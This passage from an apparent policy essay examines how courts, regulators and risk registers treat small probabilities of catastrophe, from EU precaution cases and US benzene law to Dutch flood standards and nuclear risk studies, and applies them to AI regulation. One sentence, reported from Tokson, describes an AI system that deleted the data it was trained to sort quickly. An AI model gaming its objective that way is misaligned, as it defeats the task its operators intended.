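- They should be consistent with measures in similar fields where the scientific data are complete.
- Officials should compare the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting, with an economic analysis where feasible. Public health counts for more than economic considerations.
- Officials should review the measures as the science develops.
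- The measures should make it possible to assign responsibility for producing the missing evidence.

The last condition can shift the burden of proof. EU law treats medicines, pesticides and food additives as dangerous until their makers show otherwise. According to EUR-Lex's official summary, *The precautionary principle*, consumers and their associations have to prove the danger of most other products. A licensing system for frontier AI would move that burden to developers. The Commission allows such a shift case by case but not as a general rule.

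Consistency is harder to apply to AI because people disagree about which field it resembles. A developer will compare it to ordinary software, which needs no approval, while a worried biologist will compare it to vaccines, which must be approved.

The guidelines cover dangers to the environment and to human, animal and plant health. An AI catastrophe that killed people would fit that description, but dependence on American AI companies would not. A government that wants to rebuild the economy to avoid that dependence needs another legal justification.

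### Antibiotics in animal feed

The leading case on the precautionary principle concerns antibiotics in animal feed. For many years farmers had added small doses to feed to make animals grow faster on less food. Since the 1970s scientists had warned that bacteria in the animals could become resistant and pass that resistance to people, which would leave doctors without drugs they needed. Pfizer was the world's only producer of one of these additives, virginiamycin, which belongs to a family of antibiotics called streptogramins that doctors also use to treat infections.

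Denmark banned virginiamycin in feed. Its veterinary laboratory admitted there was no acute threat, since Danish doctors did not yet use streptogramins, but warned that this could change. The Commission then consulted its Scientific Committee for Animal Nutrition, which replied in July 1998 that virginiamycin posed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark and that the Danish data did not justify a ban. The committee also explained that nobody could complete a risk assessment without figures on how much resistance passes from livestock to people.

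Days later Denmark submitted a study on live rats with new evidence that resistance could transfer. The committee replied that the study added nothing new. Other experts disagreed with the committee, and bodies including the World Health Organization had recommended ending the practice, either immediately or gradually. In December 1998 the Council, where ministers from the member states vote, banned virginiamycin and three other antibiotics from feed.

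Pfizer sued, arguing that the Council had pursued an unrealistic "zero risk" and had acted for political reasons. The president of the Court of First Instance (now the General Court) refused to suspend the ban while the case continued, reasoning that economic interests could not outweigh public health, according to the court's *Press Release No 48/99* (1999).

Segnana (2002), in *The Precautionary Principle*, sets out the two main rules from the court's September 2002 judgment. A government does not need "conclusive scientific evidence" of whether a risk is real or how serious it would be. But it cannot act on a "purely hypothetical" risk, meaning one based on conjecture that nobody has checked scientifically. According to the court's press release, reprinted in Times Higher Education's *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives*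 (2002), a risk involves "some probability" of harm, but the release does not specify how much.

The judges held that the scientific committee only advises, because its members have no democratic mandate. The Council could therefore reject the committee's opinion, provided the Council gave reasons of at least the same scientific quality. The judges were less comfortable about the rat study, because the committee's brief reply did not count as a proper scientific opinion, but they decided that the Council knew enough to take the study into account. They also gave weight to the fact that antibiotic resistance is almost impossible to reverse, and they ruled against Pfizer.

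So the Council won even though it had no figure for the probability and had acted against the advice of its own committee. But it had a good deal of evidence. Scientists had observed resistance around the world, and the Council could cite three studies linking virginiamycin in feed to resistance in people. Scientists could not establish how often this happened or how much harm it would do. With some AI dangers, such as a permanent loss of human control, experts still disagree about whether the mechanism would work at all.

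### Who sets the threshold in EU law

On the same day, in *Alpharma Inc. v Council of the European Union* (2002), the Court of First Instance decided a similar case about bacitracin zinc, another of the banned antibiotics. The scientific committee had given no opinion on this drug, but the court let the Council rely on research into related ones. The court explained that EU institutions must themselves determine the "critical probability threshold" above which a risk is unacceptable. In setting it, they may consider how severe the harm would be, how long it would last and whether it could be reversed.

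EU law therefore contains a probability threshold, but politicians set it case by case. They may accept a lower probability when the harm is worse, as the break-even formula recommends, but nobody has to do the calculation. Judges will overturn the choice only if the institutions made an obvious error, misused their powers or clearly exceeded their discretion.

Challengers who think a rule is too weak face a harder task. In 2007 Sweden persuaded the court to annul the Commission's approval of the weedkiller paraquat. Sweden had field studies in which workers' exposure exceeded the limit in EU pesticide law, and the court ruled that solid evidence raising reasonable doubts about safety justifies refusing approval. In 2011 France challenged looser controls on brain diseases in sheep and goats, arguing that scientists still did not know whether some of these diseases could infect people. The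 court reviewed the evidence, repeatedly described the risk as low or extremely low, and upheld the new rules.

In these cases the judges were willing to consider the size of a risk, but not to decide whether it was worth running.

### A one-in-a-million risk

The dispute over hormones in beef raised the question of a minimum probability more directly. The EU had banned imports of meat from cattle treated with growth hormones, and the United States and Canada challenged the ban under a trade agreement on food safety and animal and plant health. The panel that first heard the case noted that one expert's estimate represented only "a statistical range of 0 to 1 in a million". It seemed to require a larger risk.

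In 1998 the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body ruled that the agreement before it did not require a risk to reach a minimum size before a government could regulate. The agreement refers to the "potential" for harm, which the judges took to mean a possibility. They added that a responsible government may sometimes follow a minority of respected scientists, especially when the danger is life-threatening.

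The EU still lost because its ban lacked the required reasonable connection to a risk assessment. Some of the studies it cited had found the hormones safe if farmers used them properly. Others showed the hormones could cause cancer in general, but did not examine the residues left in meat.

The EU's best support was the one-in-a-million estimate from an expert named Lucier. Lucier said that about 110,000 of every million women would get breast cancer, and that one of those cases would come from eating hormone-treated meat. The Appellate Body calculated that this could mean up to 371 cancer cases in the EU, though it applied a figure for women to the whole population. It rejected the estimate because Lucier had not studied the residues, and a single opinion could not outweigh the existing studies of them. The small number of cases was not a reason for the rejection.

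This ruling is a more awkward precedent for AI legislation than Pfizer. Much like Lucier, a researcher who answers a survey on the probability of human extinction offers an informed estimate without having studied a particular route to the harm. An experiment on whether a model helps novices make a dangerous virus is more like a study of residues. The trade agreement does not cover AI, but a judge who reasoned in the same way would find it easier to uphold a law against a tested danger than one supported only by a survey.

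### Benzene and "significant risk"

The US Supreme Court has come closer to naming numbers. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the permitted concentration of benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. Benzene causes leukaemia at high concentrations, but the evidence of harm at 10 parts per million or below was weak. A Dow Chemical study had found three leukaemia deaths among 594 workers, when 0.2 would have been expected, but all three workers had probably handled other chemicals that may cause cancer.

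OSHA based its new benzene limit on a general policy for substances that cause cancer, not on evidence that 10 parts per million was dangerous. The policy was to assume that no level was safe unless somebody proved otherwise, and to set the limit as low as industry could manage. OSHA estimated that the new limit would require $266 million of equipment, up to $205 million in other costs in the first year and about $34 million a year afterwards. About 35,000 workers would breathe less benzene.

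The court struck down the limit by five votes to four. Justice Stevens (1980) wrote the main opinion in *Industrial Union Department, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute*, though only some of the justices in the majority accepted all of it. He read the law that gave OSHA its powers as requiring the agency to find a "significant" risk before setting a standard. He wrote that if a drink of chlorinated water had a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a fatal cancer, the risk clearly would not be significant. If regularly breathing petrol vapour that was 2% benzene had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being fatal, a reasonable person might well consider the risk significant and act. Stevens said the test was no "mathematical straitjacket" and left OSHA to choose a threshold between those two probabilities, which differ by a factor of a million.

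OSHA could perhaps have won with its opponents' figures. An industry witness had estimated that exposure under the old limit would cause at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. At that rate, if those workers all stayed for 45 years, up to 15 would die, or one in 2,000, which is close to Stevens's example of a significant risk. OSHA lost because it had made no finding that the risk was significant. It later assessed the risk in detail and reintroduced the limit of 1 part per million in 1987.

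Stevens also held that OSHA had to show it was "more likely than not" that long-term exposure posed a significant risk. OSHA did not have to show that the harm itself was more likely than not. A regulator applying the same test to AI would have to show that there was probably a significant chance of disaster, perhaps one in a thousand. Even this would be difficult, since experts disagree about whether one in a thousand is far too high or far too low. Stevens did allow OSHA to make cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them.

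The ruling interprets one statute, and Stevens pointed out that other American laws make companies prove that their products are safe. Chief Justice Warren Burger agreed with the result but added that Congress "is the ultimate regulator". If Congress had told OSHA to remove all the risk that industry could afford to remove, the Court might well have upheld the benzene limit.

### White House guidance on catastrophic risk

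American agencies also have to satisfy the White House before they issue a major rule. They follow Circular A-4, which contains instructions for estimating costs and benefits. In *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, Phillips-Robins (2022) proposed adding guidance to the circular on threats that could kill at least tens of millions of people. At the time, no agency had published a cost-benefit assessment of rules to control hostile AI or prevent bioterrorism.

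Phillips-Robins wanted agencies to estimate probabilities even under deep uncertainty. Someone deciding whether to visit a restaurant during a pandemic judges the risk, even without putting a number on it, and so does a regulator who decides to do nothing. On this argument, regulators cannot avoid a choice, but their numbers may still be unreliable. Phillips-Robins partly allowed for this by also asking agencies to justify their decisions in words, because calculations that combine tiny probabilities with enormous losses can easily mislead.

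The Biden administration revised the circular in November 2023. The new version let agencies account for people's aversion to risk, which makes protection against a rare but ruinous loss more valuable. It also lowered the standard discount rate to 2% a year, from the 3% and 7% used in the 2003 version. Preventing $100 billion of damage fifty years from now is worth about $37 billion today at 2%, $23 billion at 3% and $3.4 billion at 7%.

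In January 2025 President Trump ordered the White House budget office to revoke the revision and restore the 2003 version. At a 7% discount rate, the break-even probability for preventing that distant damage is about eleven times as high as at 2%, even though the evidence about the danger is the same. The older circular still recommends break-even analysis when agencies cannot quantify an important benefit.

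### Why legislatures have more room

Circular A-4 and the benzene test do not apply to Congress. Judges check whether an agency has stayed within the powers a legislature gave it, but the legislature can change those powers. In *FCC v. Beach Communications* (1993), the Supreme Court held that Congress may base an ordinary economic law on rational speculation, without evidence. Judges are stricter when a law restricts a constitutional right such as free speech, which some AI laws might do. Otherwise, Congress could act on a forecast too weak to support an OSHA rule. Germany's Constitutional Court also left parliament wide discretion over an uncertain technology in its 1978 Kalkar ruling on nuclear power.

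The European Parliament and the Council have less freedom to legislate than Congress because they must respect the EU treaties, which require measures to be proportionate. In the bacitracin case, the Court of First Instance applied this requirement in three parts: the measure must be appropriate and necessary, the institutions must choose the least burdensome of the suitable options, and the disadvantages must not be out of proportion to the aim. Where legislators have wide discretion, however, judges intervene only if the measure is "manifestly inappropriate".

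A duty on the largest AI developers to report accidents would easily pass the proportionality test. A licensing system for every developer would be harder to defend, because a challenger could ask why testing the largest models would not be enough. Proportionality therefore gives some support to pmanen's view that heavier measures need a better case, but that case can rest on the severity of the harm or the lack of alternatives, as well as on a higher probability.

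The EU also needs a legal basis in the treaties for every law. For the AI Act, it relied mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows it to harmonise national rules so that the internal market works. In 2000 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, annulled a ban on tobacco advertising because the article does not give the EU a general power to regulate the market. The EU may use the article to prevent future barriers to trade only if those barriers are likely.

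To legislate on AI under its internal-market power, the EU has to show that its member states would probably adopt conflicting rules. It does not have to show that AI would probably cause a disaster, which is the event that matters for pmanen's purposes. Once the EU has met the condition, it can aim for a high level of protection and even impose a ban. In 2004 the Court of Justice upheld a ban on selling most oral tobacco that the EU had adopted under this power.

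Juijn and colleagues want to make it easier to dismiss workers, but that change faces a different legal obstacle. The EU can set minimum protections, but it cannot make France or Spain remove stronger ones. National parliaments would have to do that, whatever the probability of falling behind in AI.

### Does existing law already cover AI catastrophe?

Tokson (2024) argues in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* that governments can already act. Narayanan and Kapoor think that nobody can put a meaningful probability on extinction caused by AI and that policymakers should not rely on such estimates. Tokson replies that governments have regulated climate change, pandemics and genetic modification without precise probabilities. When experts warn of catastrophe, Tokson would follow the maximin rule, which Sunstein defends only under certain conditions.

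Tokson also thinks that people can estimate the risk of extinction by dividing it into steps with historical precedents. AI already beats people at chess and many other tasks. Some systems have worked against their designers' purposes, such as one trained to sort data quickly that deleted the data instead. More capable species have often driven others extinct. People can give each step a probability and multiply the probabilities.

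Tokson is right about what the law permits. The EU needs neither a precise probability nor a scientific consensus, and Congress needs even less evidence. But the precedents are weaker evidence than Tokson suggests. They resemble the studies of hormones in general, because they show that each step can happen in some setting but not that the steps would follow one another in a frontier model. This evidence is probably enough for a European law that requires testing and reporting. A ban on developing frontier AI would need better evidence, or a convincing argument that nothing milder would work.

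A strict reading of the rule against hypothetical risks can also become circular, because nobody is likely to identify concrete risks if developers don't have to look for them. In a case about new methods of altering plant genes, Advocate General Michal Bobek, who advised the Court of Justice, argued that the precautionary principle did not apply because nobody had identified concrete risks. In 2018 the court disagreed and applied the existing rules on genetically modified organisms, partly because the new methods seemed to carry similar risks. AI companies hold much of the evidence about their own models, so the problem of circularity also supports compulsory testing, and a law that mainly produces evidence should need less evidence to justify it.

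The case that governments are already obliged to act is much weaker, because the precautionary principle usually permits action without requiring it. In the *Blaise* case of 2019, the Court of Justice held that EU pesticide law must give authorities enough information to assess health risks, but it found no fault with the law. According to *Fact or Fiction*, the judges checked only whether the law was adequate in general and did not apply their own standard to its details. A campaigner could argue that the AI Act must also give authorities enough information to assess risks. It would be much harder to argue that the precautionary principle requires a new statute. EU law also sets no limit for the risk of AI catastrophe like the exposure limit that helped Sweden win its case on paraquat.

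Human rights law may offer a better route. In 2024 the European Court of Human Rights found that Switzerland had violated the rights of a group of older women by doing too little about climate change. The court could rely on decades of widely accepted climate science, but nothing comparable exists for AI catastrophe. Phillips-Robins notes that the US Supreme Court has sometimes allowed agencies to treat small, uncertain risks of disaster as zero. Under current law, judges who would uphold a precautionary AI law would probably also accept a legislature's decision not to pass one.

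## How do governments rank unlikely disasters?

A national risk register is a government's list of the emergencies it considers most serious, with estimates of how likely each one is and how much harm it would do. Officials use it to compare dangers for the politicians who decide which risks to accept. If governments had a general probability threshold for action, it would probably appear in a register.

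### How the UK builds its register

The UK government published its latest *National Risk Register* in July 2026. The register is the public version of a classified assessment and lists 95 risks, from heatwaves to a nuclear miscalculation between other countries.

The UK government assigns each risk to a lead department. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero leads on a national power outage, for example, as the government explained in its response to the Covid-19 Inquiry. The lead department scores the risk, and expert panels with independent chairs then review the result, according to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026).

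Officials begin with a reasonable worst-case scenario, the worst plausible version of a disaster, which planners use to prepare. They leave out extremes they think highly unlikely. They then estimate the chance that the scenario will happen at least once in the next five years, or in the next two years for terrorism and other deliberate attacks, because those threats change faster. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) sets out five bands of likelihood, and the last column here converts them to yearly odds.

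| Score | Chance within the period | Yearly equivalent over five years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% | Below 1 in 2,500 |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 1 in 2,500 to 1 in 500 |
| 3 | 1–5% | 1 in 500 to about 1 in 100 |
| 4 | 5–25% | About 1 in 100 to 1 in 18 |
| 5 | Above 25% | Above 1 in 18 |

Officials also score the harm from 1 to 5. They consider seven kinds of damage, including deaths and injuries, economic losses and disruption to essential services. The UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025) gives the top score for fatalities to more than 1,000 deaths, and the top score for economic cost to losses in the tens of billions of pounds. Officials then plot the risk on a grid using its overall scores for likelihood and impact.

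A pandemic gets 4 for likelihood and 5 for impact. In the 2025 edition's scenario, half the population falls ill with a respiratory disease, and of those who fall ill, 4% need hospital care and 2.5% die. In a population of about 67 million, that means 33.5 million illnesses, 1.34 million hospital patients and roughly 840,000 deaths. The scenario assumes that nobody changes their behaviour and that no government measure slows the disease, so the death toll is not a forecast.

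No score on the grid commits the government to passing a law. Officials use the register to plan stockpiles, exercises and emergency responses, many of which would help in several different disasters. But the method contains a probability threshold, because officials discard the least likely versions of a disaster before scoring the rest. The guide doesn't specify that threshold. This first step can go badly wrong, and the UK Covid-19 Inquiry criticised officials for planning too narrowly around influenza.

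The five-year limit is also a problem because a danger that will probably arrive in eight years gets a low score today, even if a law to prevent it would take eight years to work.

### Where AI appears

The British government classes AI as a "chronic" risk, meaning a long-term problem that gradually erodes the economy, security or way of life. AI therefore has no separate entry on the grid, which covers "acute" risks, or sudden events that need an emergency response. Departments must still explain how AI could make those events worse, for example by making cyberattacks faster and easier to launch.

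The UK government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in July 2025, describes AI and other chronic risks without scoring their likelihood or impact, on the grounds that traditional probability assessments work less well for lasting problems that affect whole systems. The AI entry covers biased decisions, lost jobs, disinformation, fraud and the possible use of frontier AI to design a biological weapon, but it does not discuss a loss of human control. When a member of Parliament asked whether the next national risk register would cover that danger, the minister Dan Jarvis (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied that the science department's separate AI risk register already did.

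Dependence on foreign technology has its own entry among the chronic risks. Two companies controlled 70–90% of the British cloud-computing market in 2023, and the analysis warns that dominant firms could threaten to leave unless governments give them low taxes and light regulation. So the British government recognises both dangers in the European debate but does not publish a probability for either.

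The chronic label suits dependence and job losses, which would probably develop over years. It suits catastrophe less well, because an engineered pandemic or an AI system that escapes human control could become an emergency within days. Officials already assign percentage probabilities to other rare emergencies for which they have little data.

### American and European assessments

In 2022 the US Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which required the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the federal disaster agency to coordinate an assessment of threats to human civilisation over the next 30 years. RAND, a research institute, produced the assessment for them. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) examined six hazards.

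| Hazard | Likelihood, according to Willis and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet about 3 km wide | Once in about 10 million years |
| Supervolcano | Once in about 15,000 years |
| Warming of more than 4°C | Less than 1% |
| Nuclear war this century | Estimates range from negligible to more than 80% |
| Severe pandemic | No figure; natural pandemics are becoming more frequent |
| AI catastrophe | "Deeply uncertain" |

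They asked the same questions about each hazard: how it could unfold, what harm it would do, how good the evidence is, and what could reduce the danger. They counted deaths, damage to ecosystems, the breakdown of economies and governments, and the loss of human capabilities as harm.

Willis and colleagues chose not to rank the hazards by probability because they thought the evidence for several was too thin. They would have had little confidence even in estimates from a structured survey of experts. They also argued that a single number leaves out too much when the hazards are as different as an asteroid and a war. They found little data or rigorous modelling on AI, and they gave no advice on recovering from an AI disaster because nobody knows what form it would take.

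Their recommendations partly resemble pmanen's position. They want governments to fund research into all the hazards now, and to develop plans and strategies when "adequate evidence" supports the assessments. But a well-understood risk of one in a million would meet that condition, because it concerns the quality of the evidence rather than the probability of the disaster. They also want planners to adapt to uncertainties that research will never resolve. Their list of possible measures against AI risk includes a pause in development until safety protocols exist, which would be one of the most drastic laws proposed. They do not calculate how likely a catastrophe would have to be to justify a pause.

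The EU has mostly relied on its member states to assess risks, and they must send the Commission summaries of their national assessments. In March 2025 the Commission and the EU's foreign-policy chief published a strategy for a "Preparedness Union". They promised an EU-wide assessment by the end of 2026 that would cover natural disasters, accidents and hostile acts together. The strategy does not set a probability at which the EU must act.

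### How a grid can misrank risks

Even if a government did put AI on its grid, the result could be misleading. In 2008 the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed that such grids can rate a smaller risk above a larger one. Many organisations multiply the likelihood and impact scores to get a priority, although the UK register only plots them. This table gives an example using the British bands, with impact scored by deaths alone.

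| Invented risk | Chance | Deaths | Likelihood × impact | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6% | 210 | 4 × 4 = 16 | 12.6 |
| B | 4.9% | 1,000 | 3 × 4 = 12 | 49 |
| C | 0.19% | 840,000 | 1 × 5 = 5 | 1,596 |

The scores rank the risks in exactly the wrong order. A ranks above B because A's 6% falls just inside a higher band than B's 4.9%. C comes last because the scale for deaths stops at 1,000, so a disaster that kills 840,000 people scores the same as one that kills 1,001. Each step on that scale is about five times the one before. If the steps continued, 840,000 deaths would score 9, and the death of everyone in Britain would score 11.

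Cox found that grids do worst when the more harmful risks are also the less likely ones, as in this example. A planner could then do better by choosing at random. Disasters usually follow this pattern of harm and likelihood; small floods, for example, are more common than large ones.

The bottom of the likelihood scale has a similar flaw. A supervolcano that erupts once in 15,000 years has about a 0.03% chance of erupting in the next five years, which scores 1. An event a thousand times rarer would also score 1. Nobody could use the grid to apply the break-even formula to an extinction risk, because its scales don't distinguish probabilities that low or losses that large.

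Risk registers are still useful despite Cox's criticism. A hospital planner can use a rough grid to see that a pandemic is more urgent than a rail accident. But the grid is a poor tool for deciding whether a very unlikely disaster justifies an expensive law, because that requires the underlying numbers.

### Dutch flood law

The Netherlands put such numbers into law. On the night of 31 January 1953, a North Sea storm broke through dikes in the south-west of the country and killed 1,836 people. Within weeks the government appointed a commission to decide how high the new dikes should be, and the mathematician David van Dantzig worked out an answer for it.

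Van Dantzig treated the height of a dike as an economic problem. A higher dike costs more to build but reduces the expected damage from floods, and the best height minimises the sum of the two. Suppose a flood would cost €100 billion, and each extra metre of height costs €1 billion and makes a flood ten times less likely.

If the chance of a flood is 1 in 1,000 a year, the expected damage is €100 million a year. At a discount rate of 2%, all future damage has a present value of €5 billion. Another metre of flood defence would prevent 90% of that, saving €4.5 billion, so it is clearly worth building. If the chance is 1 in 10,000 a year, the remaining damage has a present value of only €0.5 billion, and another full metre would cost more than it saved.

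The exact answer is

best flood probability = (k × δ) / (α × V),

where k is the cost of an extra metre, δ is the discount rate and V is the damage from a flood. The remaining term, α, measures how quickly the probability falls as the dike rises, and is about 2.3 when each metre makes a flood ten times less likely. In this example the best probability is about 1 in 11,500 a year.

For the densely populated centre of Holland, van Dantzig's method gave a flood probability of about 1 in 125,000 a year. The commission instead told engineers to design for a water level with a 1-in-10,000 chance of occurring each year, partly because a dike does not fail as soon as the water reaches its design level. Parliament approved the building programme in 1958, and the last major storm barrier opened in 1997. The Flood Defences Act of 1996 wrote the design probabilities into law, from 1 in 10,000 for central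 Holland to 1 in 1,250 along the upper rivers.

Since 2017 Dutch law has set standards for the probability of a flood, not just of high water. For most stretches of dike they range from 1 in 300 to 1 in 100,000 a year, and they are stricter where a flood would kill many people or do a lot of economic damage. The standard beside the Borssele nuclear power station is 1 in a million. By 2050, nobody who lives behind the main dikes should have more than a 1-in-100,000 chance each year of drowning in a flood. In 2024 the government moved the figures from an act of parliament into a decree under a new planning law.

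The Dutch have spent decades rebuilding their coast to guard against events that will almost certainly not happen in the lifetime of anyone alive. This is strong evidence that a small probability can justify an expensive legal programme. But the Dutch had three kinds of knowledge that are scarce for AI.

A gauge at Hook of Holland had recorded storm tides since 1888, and in 1939 the engineer Pieter Wemelsfelder showed that higher tides became rarer in a regular way. Even so, a tide expected once in 10,000 years is far beyond anything in a 65-year record, so the mathematician David van Dantzig had to assume that the pattern continued at greater heights. There is no comparable record of AI catastrophes, large or small, from which to extrapolate.

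The Dutch also knew how the disaster would happen. Wind pushes water against the coast, the water rises over a dike or weakens it, and the land behind it floods. Researchers can study some AI dangers in a similar way, for example by testing whether a model can break into a computer network, but how humans could permanently lose control of AI is still disputed.

AI policy is furthest behind Dutch flood policy in measuring whether the remedy works. An engineer can measure a dike and estimate how much protection another metre would give. It is so uncertain which legal measures would work against AI disasters that Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026), in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, asked 24 American experts which ones looked most promising. No inspector could currently tell whether a company complied with an AI law that allowed no more than a 1-in-100,000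 chance of catastrophe a year.

### Why politicians neglect unlikely disasters

Before the 1953 flood, Dutch government engineers, including Johan van Veen, warned that many dikes were too low. They had good numbers, but the government provided the money only after the flood.

Elections help to explain why a government might spend more on disaster relief than on preparation. In 2009 the political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared county results in US presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with federal disaster spending. Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on relief but not for spending on preparation. Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar of preparation prevented about $15 of future damage. Yet from 1985 to 2004 the federal government spent an average of $195 million a year on preparation and $3.05 billion a year on relief, nearly 16 times as much.

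Healy and Malhotra concluded that voters are short-sighted. The political scientists Sean Gailmard and John Patty offer a more charitable explanation, based on a mathematical model. Voters can see whether relief arrives, but they cannot easily tell whether a preventive project is necessary or a favour to a politician's friends, so not rewarding prevention can be sensible. On either account, voters give politicians little reward for preventing a disaster.

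Politicians have different incentives for AI safety laws and for laws meant to reduce dependence on American AI. A data centre built to reduce that dependence brings construction jobs and an opening ceremony, whether or not the dependence would have done any harm. If a safety law prevents a catastrophe, nobody sees what it prevented. Politicians may therefore demand less evidence for reducing dependence, even though it is far more expensive.

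Voters are also prone to the probability neglect that Sunstein described. The psychologists Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee found that people largely ignored the odds when they imagined pain, but not when they thought about money. Asked how much they would pay to avoid a painful but harmless electric shock, people typically said $7 if the chance of a shock was 1%, and only $10 if it was 99%. To avoid a $20 fine, the typical answers at the same odds were $1 and $18.

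Other people ignore the danger. The economists Gary McClelland, William Schulze and Don Coursey had participants in a laboratory bid for insurance against a loss with a 1% chance of happening. Many bid nothing, others bid far more than the expected loss, and few bid close to it. If voters respond to AI in the same way, they will be indifferent until something alarming happens, and then demand that their government act, with little regard for the odds. However, the experiments used small stakes and did not put participants under the stress of a real disaster.

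### How officials respond to probabilities

Politicians and officials have more practice with such decisions, but they make some of the same mistakes. In a 2018 study, Lior Sheffer and colleagues gave decision problems to members of parliament in Belgium, Canada and Israel. The politicians' willingness to take a risk depended strongly on how the researchers described it, even when the outcomes were identical. A minister might therefore react differently to a 5% chance of disaster than to a 95% chance of safety.

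Eva Vivalt and Aidan Coville studied how policymakers at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops changed their views after seeing new research. The policymakers responded more to good news than to bad, and gave too little weight to how uncertain the results were. This matters for AI because the range around an estimate is often more informative than the estimate. An official who remembers "5%" but forgets that credible experts' estimates range from nearly zero to well over 10% would miss how much the experts disagree.

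Some evidence also supports giving officials numbers. Jeffrey Friedman, Jennifer Lerner and Richard Zeckhauser presented national security professionals with hypothetical decisions and described the chances either in words or as percentages. Those who saw percentages were less willing to support risky actions and more interested in gathering further information. But when the professionals had to estimate probabilities themselves, using numbers made them more overconfident. Ministers may be better off using numerical forecasts from people with good forecasting records than making their own.

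Few studies have looked at how legislators respond to information about AI. Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff emailed more than 7,000 American state legislators on behalf of a think tank that works on AI policy. Some emails told a story about AI and others offered expert information. Both drew more interest than a plain message, and the stories drew about as much as the expert information. This partly supports the commenter who defended the Europe 2031 scenario as a fire alarm, although clicking on a link is a much smaller commitment than voting for a law.

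In surveys from 2022 and 2023, most local American officials wanted the government to oversee AI, and many felt too poorly informed to make decisions about it. Support among Republicans rose to a majority after ChatGPT appeared, which suggests that a vivid new product can change officials' views without a new estimate of catastrophic risk. The surveys did not measure how probable a catastrophe would have to be before officials would support a costly law. Researchers could find out by showing legislators the same bill, telling different groups that the chance of disaster is 0.1%, 1% or 10%, and comparing how many in each group would vote for it.

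## What does nuclear policy show about acting on small probabilities?

Governments faced an early version of the AI problem in the 1950s, when they had to write laws for civil nuclear power, a technology whose worst-case accident had never happened. They had no long record of small reactor accidents to extrapolate from, whereas the Dutch had decades of data on storm tides.

### A worst case without a probability

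The US Congress wanted private companies to build reactors, but insurers would not cover the largest accident they could imagine. A congressional committee therefore asked how bad that accident could be, and Brookhaven National Laboratory answered in 1957 with a study, WASH-740. WASH-740 estimated that an accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion of property damage if a reactor lost its cooling water, and then its emergency cooling and its containment, the sealed building around it, both failed.

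The study contained no usable probability. The Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, polled experts and arrived at a probability of about one in a million per reactor each year (Wellock, 2021, *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*). The commission admitted that "no one knows now or will ever know" the exact figure.

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act the same year. Reactor operators had to buy all the insurance they could get, which was then $60 million, and the government promised up to $500 million more. The Act capped liability at the total of $560 million, about 8% of the property damage in Brookhaven's worst case. Congress has renewed the Act several times, most recently in 2024 for another 40 years. Operators are now responsible for a pool of more than $16 billion, but liability is still capped.

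Congress was willing to legislate on a guess of one in a million, though it did so to help the industry and left the public to bear most of the largest losses. Since 1954 it had also required a licence for every private reactor, without waiting for evidence that an accident was likely. This is an imperfect precedent against pmanen's view that major legal change needs a high probability, because the 1954 law relaxed a government monopoly that began with the atomic bomb, whereas a licensing law for AI would restrict companies that are already free to build it.

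The missing probability soon became a political problem. By the time Brookhaven updated its study in the mid-1960s, reactors had grown, and the worst case rose to perhaps 45,000 deaths. The operating record was so short that a contractor could conclude only that a major accident would happen no more than once in 500 years of a reactor's operation. At that maximum rate, 1,000 reactors would average two major accidents a year. A second estimate, based partly on judgement, ranged from one in 100 million to one in 10 quadrillion. The commission's staff considered the estimates useless, and the commission did not release the update until 1973, when a lawyer for antinuclear groups threatened to sue.

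### How engineers estimate an accident nobody has seen

In probabilistic risk assessment, analysts divide a rare accident into more common failures, estimate how often each one happens, and combine the estimates. They start with something that could go wrong, such as a broken cooling pipe, and draw an event tree, a diagram that branches according to whether each safety system works.

Suppose a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years of operation, emergency cooling fails in 1 of every 100 such breaks, and the containment fails in 1 of every 10 core melts.

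| Emergency cooling | Containment | Result | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Not needed | Core survives | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Fails | Holds | Core melts, little radiation escapes | About 1 in 110,000 |
| Fails | Fails | Core melts, large release | 1 in 1,000,000 |

Analysts repeat this for every initial failure they can think of and add up the probabilities of the branches that end in a melted core. They get the 1-in-100 figure for emergency cooling from a fault tree, which works backwards from a system's failure to the pump faults, valve faults and human errors that could cause it. Engineers have records of how often pumps and valves fail, so they can estimate the probability of an accident that has never happened.

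The method is most likely to mislead when failures share a cause. If two pumps each fail 1 time in 100, independently of each other, both will fail 1 time in 10,000. But if a wiring fire would disable both, and such a fire happens 1 time in 1,000, the chance of losing both is about eleven times higher. Even with good data on the pumps, an analyst who leaves out the fire will greatly underestimate the risk.

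### The Reactor Safety Study and Three Mile Island

In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission recruited Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to apply this method to American reactors. Sixty people worked on the project for three years. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had by then replaced the old commission as regulator, published the results as the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975). The study put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor each year, or 1 in 200 for a fleet of 100 reactors. It estimated that most melts would kill nobody within the first year. For the same fleet, it put the chance of an accident with 1,000 or more early deaths at one in a million a year, about the same as the chance of a meteorite killing that many Americans.

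According to Wellock, officials had expected Rasmussen to confirm that a meltdown was a one-in-a-million event, but his estimate was about 50 times higher. He also found that most of the danger came from small leaks, human error and failures with a common cause, rather than the huge pipe breaks regulators had concentrated on.

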